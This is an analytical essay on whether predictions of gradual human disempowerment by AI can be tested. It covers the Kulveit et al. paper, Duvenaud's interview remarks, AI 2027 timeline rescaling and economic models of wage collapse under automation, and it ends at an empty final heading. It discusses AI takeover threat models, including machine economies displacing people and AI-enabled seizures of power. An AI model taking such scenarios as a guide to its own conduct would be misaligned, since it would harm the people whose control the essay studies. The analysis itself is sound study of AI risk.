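# Predictions of Human Disempowerment by AI: Tied to Dates or to Capability Milestones

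## The claim of gradual disempowerment and what it says about timing

Gradual disempowerment is the claimed process by which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues posted in January 2025. A version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper describes a process in which each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks and people still end up with little say over how their societies run. Discussions of AI catastrophe have commonly centred instead on a system that escapes control and seizes power.

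The claim of gradual disempowerment is hard to test. Suppose researchers choose measures of human influence in advance, such as labour's share of income or how closely policy follows public opinion, and after ten years these have not fallen below their earlier trend. This could mean that the claim is wrong, or that AI has not yet reached the level on which the claim depends. Deciding between the two depends on what the paper commits to about timing, and "Gradual Disempowerment" commits to less than one might expect.

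### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the large societal systems people take part in, such as markets and governments, are fairly well aligned at the moment but are not guaranteed to stay so. They call a societal system aligned when it broadly rewards and produces outcomes that satisfy human preferences, whereas in AI research the word usually describes a machine that pursues the aims its designers or users intend.

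The second step of the argument is that this alignment has two sources. Explicit alignment comes from people's efforts to steer a system, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the system's reliance on human labour and thought. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

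David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, mostly emphasised implicit alignment when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He pointed out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He also cited the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began educating its people in the 1700s, against the wishes of its elites, because armies with muskets needed a schooled population. If ordinary people gained their standing because the military needed them, they could lose it when that need ends. Duvenaud's example of Canada is weaker. He said the country cut its COVID lockdowns short because the economy needed people at work, but voters were also tired of lockdowns, and a government that gives way to voters is showing explicit alignment.

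Third, as societal systems come to rely less on human labour and cognition, both kinds of alignment weaken. Even the explicit kind does, because much of what people can do to press a government depends on the work they do. Duvenaud gives the example of the convoy of Canadian truckers who drove to the capital to protest against a vaccine rule and honked there for weeks, which they could not have done if they no longer drove trucks for a living.

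The fourth step is that AI will worsen faults that societal systems already have. Where a market rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than humans did. For example, makers of clickbait know what they are making and many viewers regret watching it, but giving every maker a loyal AI assistant would not change what the market rewards. The fifth step is that the systems depend on one another, so problems in one spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and opinion, which can make it harder for citizens to use the state to protect their place in the economy. The sixth step is the conclusion that if these systems drift away from human preferences together, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to sustain themselves. Kulveit and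 colleagues regard the loss as effectively irreversible and class it as an existential catastrophe.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also distinguishes two degrees of loss in the economy, culture and states. Relative disempowerment means that the human share of influence shrinks, though people may keep getting richer and better served. Absolute disempowerment means that people lose the ability to secure what they need. Duvenaud's nearest historical parallel is the English aristocracy, who held the land and the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms in a country that had become much richer. The distinction makes the claim harder to test, because relative disempowerment could be well advanced after a decade in which nearly everyone's income had risen.

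### What the authors have written about timing

Kulveit and colleagues attach no date to any of these steps. Their survey of related work includes a dated forecast, but it is by another AI researcher, Andrew Critch. Their own statements about timing are scattered through the paper and point in two directions.

Some passages in *Gradual Disempowerment* link the change to displacement. The paper predicts that institutions' incentives to grow will no longer be tied to human welfare "once" more competitive machines have displaced human participation. On this account, people are protected only while they are needed. The paper's figure on wages fits the same reasoning.

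Other passages in "Gradual Disempowerment" suggest an earlier start. The paper argues that "even an incremental increase" in AI capabilities is enough to create a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment, without a "single transformative advance". It says that decision-makers will "soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement, and that some of the incentives operate "even now". It also describes anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and companies put less into human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless.

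Much of this language implies less about timing than it seems to. AI can improve in small steps and still do most of its damage to human influence at the end, when it can replace nearly everyone. "Soon" describes when managers and officials will feel pressure, and they may resist it for years before anybody loses influence. Anticipatory disinvestment is a stronger claim about timing, because it works through expectations and so should begin before AI can do the jobs in question. If it is real, there should be early signs of it, for instance in training budgets or university enrolments.

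The conference version is just as vague. Its abstract still says that "even incremental improvements" in AI can undermine human influence, and that control weakens "as AI increasingly replaces" human labour and cognition. Kulveit and colleagues knowingly leave the timing open, since they list whether thresholds or tipping points exist as a question for further research.

Duvenaud was more forthcoming in the 80,000 Hours interview, though hardly more consistent. He said gradual disempowerment is "happening in a few small ways already", but his examples were weak. One was that ordinary people could not invest directly in AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which were still privately held, but that is a case of some humans shutting out others. He also mentioned OpenAI's attempt that month to retire GPT-4o, which drew protests from users who had grown attached to it. He conceded that this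 was not itself an example of disempowerment, since the users wanted the model and got it, but he worried that people might campaign for resources to go to AIs.

Elsewhere in the same conversation, he placed the danger much later. He said there might be "a long period where things are kind of OK", with people living comfortably while a machine economy grows around them. The frightening phase would come once that economy had doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce, although he thought humans might lose the contest for political power sooner. He also said he would not be very scared of a government run by machines if humans were still indispensable in some important roles. This concession implies that even extensive automation would leave people fairly safe as long as it stayed incomplete.

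Duvenaud also described a turning point well short of complete automation. He argued that once perhaps 30% or 40% of people have a great deal of free time, a state could no longer tolerate protest as effective as today's and would feel forced to restrict it. Wiblin asked whether a country would turn autocratic as soon as AI had replaced its workers, and Duvenaud thought it more likely that support for democracy would decline gradually. His answer implies a delay between the replacement of workers and the political outcome, but he did not say how long it would be.

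In the interview, Duvenaud gave one dated forecast, a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning that almost everything he values has been destroyed. The estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely course is partial gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of AI alignment or a much faster seizure of power.

His co-authors' later posts are similarly ambiguous about timing. Raymond Douglas, in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (May 2025), summarised the concern as the need to align civilisation before it "ceases to need us", which makes the end of human usefulness the decisive event. But he also wrote that society already contains many patterns that seek influence, with or without new ones from machine learning. A commenter doubted the value of making AI a better partner for human workers, since full automation would presumably follow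 quickly anyway. Douglas agreed that full automation was the probable default, but he still wanted to lengthen the period in which a human with an AI outperforms an AI alone, partly to delay human redundancy. The commenter replied that they could not hold in their head a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper, a difficulty that is understandable where timing is concerned.

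A month earlier, *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) had described a mechanism that starts early. Its example is a city that falls to organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, and each weakening of the city's defences makes the next one easier. A similar spiral involving AI would begin with small losses, which would help cause larger ones.

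David Krueger, another co-author, considered an earlier start in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year after the paper. He wrote that one could argue gradual disempowerment is already occurring through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it "a bit unclear how far back to go". But when he restated what he called the paper's main argument, he said that companies and governments now achieve their goals best by using humans, and that "in the future" they will do so best by using AI. Krueger admitted that the concept and the argument for it remain somewhat jumbled together in his mind. This matters in practice because, if the decline began decades ago, it is already part of the trend used to judge whether a decade was quiet, and human influence could keep falling at the old rate without anyone counting it.

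Public presentations of the idea vary in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (December 2025) introduces the subject as disempowerment after AGI, meaning after AI can match humans at nearly all cognitive work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a notice from Duvenaud's university about an article he wrote for *The Guardian*, instead describes a "more immediate danger" that is already unfolding.

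### The threshold version and the continuous version

These statements can be read as two different claims. In the threshold version, humans lose little influence until AI can replace most human labour, and then lose a great deal. In the continuous version, human influence falls roughly in step with each increase in AI use.

The two versions predict different things for the early years. Suppose the share of human work done by AI rises from 5% to 30% over a decade. The continuous version predicts that people would lose about as much influence in that decade as in any later period when the share rises by another 25 points. Under the threshold version, they would lose almost none, but that would be no reason to expect a small loss when the share reaches 90%.

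Outside readers have tended to pick up the version of the claim tied to a capability threshold. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has written about the risk of AI-assisted coups, praised the paper's argument that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete. Wiblin's written summary of the interview with Duvenaud likewise describes disempowerment as a result of AI that can do all human work.

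The most distinctive idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* is implicit alignment, which behaves like a threshold, at least in Duvenaud's account, where people being needed for some important things is enough to keep a government within bounds. Explicit alignment has no such threshold. Voters can lose touch with what their government does, and workers can lose bargaining power in one industry after another, long before machines can do everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* may sound undecided because it describes two processes with different timetables. It does not say so, however, and the third step of its argument, where less reliance on humans simply means less alignment, reads most naturally as a continuous decline. A critic who expects early signs is therefore not misreading the paper.

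Duvenaud compared the difficulty of detecting disempowerment to a turkey's difficulty in judging its farmer's intentions. Each feeding seems to show that the farmer means well, but the turkey would also be fed if the farmer were fattening it for slaughter. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio for the turkey's daily meal is about one, so the turkey can learn almost nothing from it. A decade in which AI use grew a good deal without signs of disempowerment would have a ratio well below one for the continuous version of the claim, and would count against it.

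The threshold version yields no prediction about any particular decade until someone adds an auxiliary hypothesis, a further assumption needed to derive a testable prediction from a theory. Here the assumption would be that AI will be able to replace most human labour early enough in the decade for the consequences to appear by its end. If the decade ends without those consequences, a defender can drop that assumption and keep the claim.

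## Predictions tied to dates, to capability and to adoption

Dropping the assumption about when AI will be ready can be reasonable for a defender, since many useful predictions have no date. A doctor can warn a patient that an illness will return within a month of stopping treatment without knowing when, or whether, the patient will stop. The warning can still turn out false, because the doctor has specified what has to happen first and how long to wait afterwards. The claim of gradual disempowerment includes a rough idea of what has to happen first but almost no indication of how long to wait.

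A calendar-indexed prediction is a prediction that something will happen by a stated date, such as that labour's share of American income will fall below 40% by 2037. (Kulveit and colleagues put the share at around 60% of GDP, where it has stayed for over a century.) It has the form P(outcome by t) = p, where t is the date and p is the probability the forecaster assigns.

A capability-indexed prediction is a prediction that something will happen within a stated time after AI becomes able to do a stated thing. The same forecaster might say that labour's share will fall below 40% within ten years of AI being able to do any desk job for less than a human's wage. The form is now P(outcome within k years of the milestone | milestone) = p, where the vertical bar means "given that", k is the number of years allowed, and the milestone is the level of AI capability or adoption that the prediction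 is conditional on. Telling whether AI has reached that level is a separate, hard problem.

An adoption-indexed prediction is that something will happen within a stated time after AI is actually doing a stated share of human work, such as half of all paid work. How closely policy follows public opinion would be a better outcome to predict than labour's share of income, which would fall almost automatically once AI did half the work. A prediction about labour's share could therefore come true without showing whether people had lost their say in other matters.

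Kulveit and colleagues move between capability and adoption without saying so. They write that money will stop flowing mainly to workers if AI labour "replaces human labor", and soon afterwards describe what happens when machines "become capable" of the full range of human cognitive tasks. They can treat the two as close because they expect competition to drive adoption, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight would lose out to firms that don't. Wiblin was more cautious in the 80,000 Hours interview. He granted that economists have good reasons to expect mass unemployment from AI to take quite a while, and he pictured businesses redesigning their factories and offices around machines. He saw this as only a delay, but a delay can determine whether a prediction with a ten-year limit comes true.

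### What "if" means in a forecast

In elementary logic, "if A then B" is a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. On this reading, if AI never becomes able to replace most human labour, the prediction "if AI can replace most human labour, people will lose their influence" is true, but so is "if AI can replace most human labour, people will gain influence". Anyone who defends the first prediction on this ground has equal reason to defend the second.

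Numbers can make the mistake harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI reaches the milestone by 2037, and a 20% chance that people would then lose their influence. The material conditional is false only if AI reaches the milestone and people keep their influence, which has a probability of 10% × 80%, or 8%. The forecaster can therefore be 92% confident in the "if … then" sentence while thinking that people would probably keep their influence even if AI reached the milestone.

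A prediction tied to a capability milestone should use the conditional probability of the outcome given the milestone, here 20%. This is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of the milestone. If the milestone is never reached, nobody learns whether 20% was a good estimate, and a bet on it would be void.

After a decade without the milestone, a defender of the prediction would have to rely on a counterfactual, such as "If AI had been able to replace most human labour by 2030, people would have lost their influence." Unlike the material conditional, this claim is not automatically true when the milestone is missed. But because it concerns events that did not happen, the decade's measurements do not test it directly. Its support would have to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the mechanism or places where something similar did happen.

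Counterfactuals and conditional probabilities can also differ before the event. AI might reach the milestone early because governments had failed to regulate it, and governments that weak might let their citizens lose influence for other reasons. The probability of disempowerment given an early milestone would then be high, even if the early arrival itself did little of the damage. Forecasters can use this conditional probability, but a legislature deciding whether to slow AI down needs the counterfactual, because it wants to know what the delay would change.

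### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for making predictions conditional in his 1948 lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", later reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He opposed the belief, which he found in Marx, that social science should foretell the course of history as astronomers foretell eclipses. Popper argued that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. They link one change to another, as when water in a kettle boils if someone heats it enough. Social scientists can make such predictions too. An economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody enforces the rules, without knowing whether a government is about to control prices.

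A conditional prediction becomes an unconditional prophecy when someone adds the historical claim that its conditions hold. Popper thought people could do this over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system comes close to this, unlike modern society. By his standard, "people will have lost their influence by 2050" is a prophecy, whereas "people will lose their influence once AI does their work" at least has the conditional form of a scientific prediction.

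The form alone is not enough, because Popper also held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which amounts to saying that there are no perpetual motion machines, so a single one would refute it. "People will lose their influence within ten years of the milestone" rules out a society whose citizens still have their influence ten years after the milestone. Without the words "within ten years" it rules out nothing, because a defender can always wait longer. Attaching a probability also weakens the prediction, since a forecaster who gives the outcome a 60% chance allows a 40% chance that it won't happen.

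Popper's argument is also difficult to apply to AI because the world as a whole will pass a given AI milestone only once, whereas anyone can boil a kettle again and many countries have tried price controls. A forecaster who wants repeated trials would have to make the prediction about separate industries or countries, which may reach the milestone at different times.

### From a condition to a date

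Popper's point about adding a historical claim can be put as a formula. A capability-indexed prediction becomes a calendar-indexed one when the forecaster adds a view about when the milestone will come:

P(outcome by t) = Σ P(milestone in year s) × P(lag ≤ t − s) + P(outcome by t without the milestone)

The lag is the time between the milestone and the outcome, and it counts as infinite if the outcome never follows. The sign Σ means adding up the products for every possible milestone year s up to t. In this simple version, the lag has the same probabilities whichever year the milestone comes. That may be wrong, since a society with ten more years to prepare might hold out for longer. In that case, a careful forecaster would use a separate set of probabilities for each s.

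Suppose that the milestone is equally likely to come in each year from 2028 to 2037, and that the outcome cannot happen without it. Suppose also that the probability of the outcome rises by 6 percentage points for each year after the milestone, up to a maximum of 60%. If the milestone comes in 2028, the outcome has nine years to happen by 2037 and a 54% chance of doing so. If the milestone comes in 2029, the chance is 48%, and so on down to zero for 2037. The average of these ten figures is 27%, which is the overall probability of the outcome by 2037.

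If the forecaster expects the milestone ten years later, with equal probability in each year from 2038 to 2047, the probability of the outcome by 2037 drops from 27% to 0%, and the probability by 2047 is 27%. The forecaster has not changed their mind about how AI will affect society after the milestone. They still expect the probability to rise by 6 points each year, up to 60%.

Working back from a dated figure to the condition behind it is much harder. A second forecaster might be certain that the milestone will come in 2028, but think the probability of the outcome rises by only 3 points a year after that, up to 30%. That also gives 27% by 2037, nine years later. The two forecasters would publish the same dated prediction, although one thinks the milestone is twice as dangerous as the other does.

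The last term of the formula is close to zero in the threshold version of the claim, as in the example, but not in the continuous version, where much of the risk falls in years before any milestone. In the continuous version, a ten-year delay would therefore reduce the dated figure, but not to zero.

Adoption adds a further delay after capability. Suppose that AI starts doing most of the work five years after it becomes able to, and that the 6 points a year start only then. With capability arriving between 2028 and 2037 as before, adoption arrives between 2033 and 2042, and the probability of the outcome by 2037 is 6% instead of 27%. Two people who agree about when AI will be capable and what its use does to society could therefore give probabilities that differ by more than a factor of four if one of them leaves out the adoption delay.

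### How real forecasts fit

Published forecasts tend to mix these forms. Andrew Critch's 2024 forecast, the dated one in Kulveit and colleagues' survey of related work, is about what follows AGI, so it depends on both when AGI arrives and how long the consequences take. If AGI came ten years later than Critch expected, the forecast's date would be wrong even if he were right about everything AGI leads to.

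Duvenaud's 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100 is tied to a date and includes no milestone, but the date is so distant that mistakes about the speed of AI progress have little effect on the forecast. In the example above, the probability of the outcome by 2100 is 60% whether the milestone comes between 2028 and 2037 or ten years later. The drawback of such a distant date is that hardly anyone who hears the forecast now will be alive to check it.

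Duvenaud came closer to a prediction tied to adoption in the same 80,000 Hours interview. He suggested that the faster seizure of power he expects, such as a coup, might come once much of the military is automated, or once citizens' ties to the state are much weaker. Outsiders could observe military automation, at least roughly. But he didn't say how soon a coup would follow, so thirty years of an automated military without one would not contradict his prediction.

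Even a forecast with a clear date may leave the event unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who discuss AI timelines are often talking about different things. The events he distinguishes include the development of a system with particular capabilities, its first impact in the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out), and visible takeover by AI. The development of a system is a milestone in the sense used here, whereas the point of no return and visible takeover are outcomes, each with its own lag. The point of no return matters most for gradual disempowerment, and it is also the event that people could most easily pass without noticing.

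Some dated forecasts contain other kinds of conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. They assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. If a government did impose a slowdown, a late superhuman coder would not count against their forecast.

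A forecast like this supplies the first factor in the formula, the spread of possible milestone years, but does not predict what happens to people's influence afterwards. The spread was wide in this case. Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by 2030, his median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. The ten-year delay in the worked example is not excessive given those ranges.

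### Rescaling the AI 2027 scenario

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their forecast as background research for a more famous document, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story of AI progress up to the end of 2027, with two alternative endings. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive many years after 2027 but only a few years before it. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the output of a newer model run on median settings, which exaggerates how far the forecast had slipped.

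By early 2026 the AI Futures Project could compare the scenario's first year with what had happened. The main question in its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. In this method, a forecaster writes down a concrete trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or going somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the scenario and shifts its remaining dates earlier or later to match.

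The answer in February was roughly 65% of the predicted speed. Behind that number was a good deal of variation:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the scenario had a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, barely above the 72% from which the prediction started.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
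- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The leading company in the scenario got there in June.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace or at 0.66 times, depending on whether one uses a central trajectory from the original model or the one on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

The headline figure of 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of fifteen in total, would not dominate. That is a sensible reason, but treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the 65% is only a rough figure.

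In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% speed, that range becomes about 32 to 51 months (each figure divided by 0.65), so the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Its members' forecasts moved later and then earlier. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In a note added to the grading post in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026)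 put the pace at about 75%.

The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

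Rescaling preserves the order of events in the scenario and their relative spacing. This is useful because a scenario can be right about what leads to what and wrong about the year. The AI Futures Project published new dates each time it used the method, and in 2026 those dates moved earlier, so it has not used rescaling merely to excuse delays.

Rescaling changes the length of a lag. Dividing by 0.65 stretches the one-year lag between automated coding and superintelligence to about a year and a half. But nothing that happened in 2025 was evidence about how long that stage takes, since nobody had reached the start of it. The method uses evidence about progress toward automated coding to change a conditional prediction about what follows it. In the worked example, this would be like cutting the 6 points a year to 4 because the milestone was late.

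A single speed can also hide differences in how fast parts of a scenario are progressing. In February, the group judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was behind the scenario. By November, a closely related measure was five months ahead of it, so no constant multiplier fits both observations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a similar objection to the November update. He argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. They think that step may require data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck like this plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side. His objection holds whether or not the bottleneck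 is real, because fast progress towards one milestone is weak evidence about how far away the next one is from there.

Predicting gradual disempowerment requires a further step, from what AI can do to how much say people have, and forecasters have a worse record on such questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021. The technical forecasts held up well. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant. The political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly did not hold up. If that pattern continues, a forecaster could get the date of the milestone right and still be badly wrong about the lag. The 65% figure could not have revealed such an error, because it was based on quantities such as test scores, revenue and computing power,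 none of which measured citizens' influence.

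## Why little might change until AI can replace most human work

The threshold version of the claim is right only if something protects people's influence while machines take over more of their work, then stops protecting it late in the process. Economists have described a mechanism like this for wages, and Kulveit and colleagues borrow it in a graph of one possible future. In the graph, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed number of years. Wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do the last tasks.

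### Four scenarios for wages

The graph is based on simulations that the economists Korinek and Suh ran in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Their model divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing power a machine needs. Each year, machines become able to do more complex tasks. The economy needs every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Machines and workers are interchangeable in any task that machines can do.

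Automation then affects wages in two ways. It puts plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so each additional worker adds less. Korinek and Suh prove that if the stock of machines is fixed, the first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels.

In the scenario closest to the graph, machines become able to do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would have no reason to slow automation until about year 14. In a faster version, with full automation after five years, wages collapse after about three.

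The other two scenarios end better for workers. In one, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Some work is always left for people, and wages rise indefinitely while output grows by about 2% a year. In the other, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

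Kulveit and colleagues are right to present their graph as a potential trajectory, because the collapse depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think they do because the human brain has finite computing capacity. If there is no maximum, people might always be needed for something. Even then, wages would collapse if machines took over the remaining tasks faster than the economy could accumulate capital.

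### A small model of the collapse

A simpler version of the model shows where the collapse comes from. Suppose that each unit of output requires one unit of every task, so that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. The economy has 1 unit of labour and 9 units of machines, and one unit of either does the same amount of work. Machines can do a share b of the tasks. This share includes everything that machines took over before AI existed, so it does not start at zero today. (In Korinek and Suh's simulations it starts at about 61%.)

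Workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. One unit of labour spread over a share 1 − b of the tasks provides 1/(1 − b) units of each, and the machines can provide 9/b units of each of theirs. When b is 0.5, the workers can provide 2 units of each human task while the machines could provide 18 units of each automated task. Output is therefore 2, and most of the machines stand idle. An extra machine would add nothing, so machines earn nothing and all income goes to labour. The wage is

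w = 1/(1 − b), as long as b is below 0.9.

At b = 0.9, workers and machines can each provide 10 units of their tasks. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the human tasks require, and the surplus workers move to automated tasks, where each is worth as much as a machine. Competition then lowers all wages to what a machine earns. The economy has 10 interchangeable units of labour and machines, which produce 10 units of output and earn 1 each. The wage drops from nearly 10 to 1, and labour's share of income from 100% to 10%.

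When the wage collapses at the threshold, output stays at 10, so someone who watched only GDP would not notice the collapse.

The table compares the small model with one in which tasks can partly replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks can replace each other, is 0 in the small model and 0.5 in the right-hand columns, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Everything else is the same.

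| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, elasticity 0 | Labour's share, elasticity 0 | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Labour's share, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 100% | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 5 | 100% | 3.2 | 36% |
| Just under 90% | Nearly 10 | 100% | Just over 1 | Just over 10% |
| Above 90% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage peaks at about 4.3 when machines can do 68% of tasks, then falls back to 1 by the time they can do 90%. Easier substitution doesn't change the point at which workers stop being scarce, but it replaces the sudden drop with a long decline, which would give workers plenty of warning.

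More machines, by contrast, would raise the threshold. With K units of machines per unit of labour, it is at b = K/(1 + K), so 99 machines would move it from 90% to 99%. The wage would also fall further once automation passed the threshold, from nearly 100 to 1. Workers stay scarce only while the stock of machines is above b/(1 − b), which is 19 at 95% automation and 99 at 99%. At 100%, no finite stock is enough. If automation pauses at 95% after wages have collapsed, however, wages can recover once the stock grows above 19 units, as happens in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario. Such a collapse would not be the effectively irreversible loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

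The model also assumes that any worker can do any task. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in an extension where workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Automation then reaches people at different times, and a shrinking group of highly skilled workers can earn more and more while everyone else's wages collapse. In another extension, which adds a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually collapse even if there is no limit to the complexity of human tasks. But if AI also automates research, technological progress can make wages rise again after the collapse. The pattern that best suits the threshold version, a smooth rise followed by one sudden fall, is therefore a special case.

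### Bottleneck tasks and wages after AGI

In the small model, human tasks hold back the whole economy until machines can do nearly all of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, and calculate how much they limit the gains from AI. Suppose machines became infinitely good at work that accounts for a share s of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output would be multiplied by

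(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

They assume that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3. Infinitely productive machines would then raise GDP by only about 18%. With σ at 0.5, the gain would be 50%.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. When they fitted the model to the past performance of American business, incomes over the first 75 years were almost the same whether machines would eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. After that, if machines do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows and labour's share of income approaches 100%, because human work is the only thing still scarce. The threshold version therefore depends on whether machines can do the last 3% of tasks, which no one could tell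 from 75 years of growth figures.

The period of little change is much shorter if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In that simulation, economic growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and with full automation it becomes infinite before 2060. Forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 would presumably find this simulation more realistic.

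Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He still accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to a blog post about the essay, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But he also warns that weak links may bring the risks forward. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system, and damage to one link can do great harm to the whole chain.

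*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines the economy after AGI, which it defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Because wages do not keep up with economic growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

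Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, where "before" means in an economy with no computing power at all. Roughly, if they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as people used to and produce more. In the small model, the wage is 1 with no computing power (b = 0) and 1 again after the collapse, so Restrepo's result holds even though workers have just lost nine-tenths of their income. He acknowledges that the argument fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for a limited resource.

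In Restrepo's model, whether wages fall suddenly depends on whether computing power is scarce. If it is plentiful, machines take over each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and the wages of people with a given skill drop abruptly when AI masters the last task that needs that skill. If computing power is scarce, firms automate work some time after AI becomes able to do it, and total wages rise smoothly. AI could then reach a capability milestone years before it affected the people whose work it could do.

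### From wages to influence

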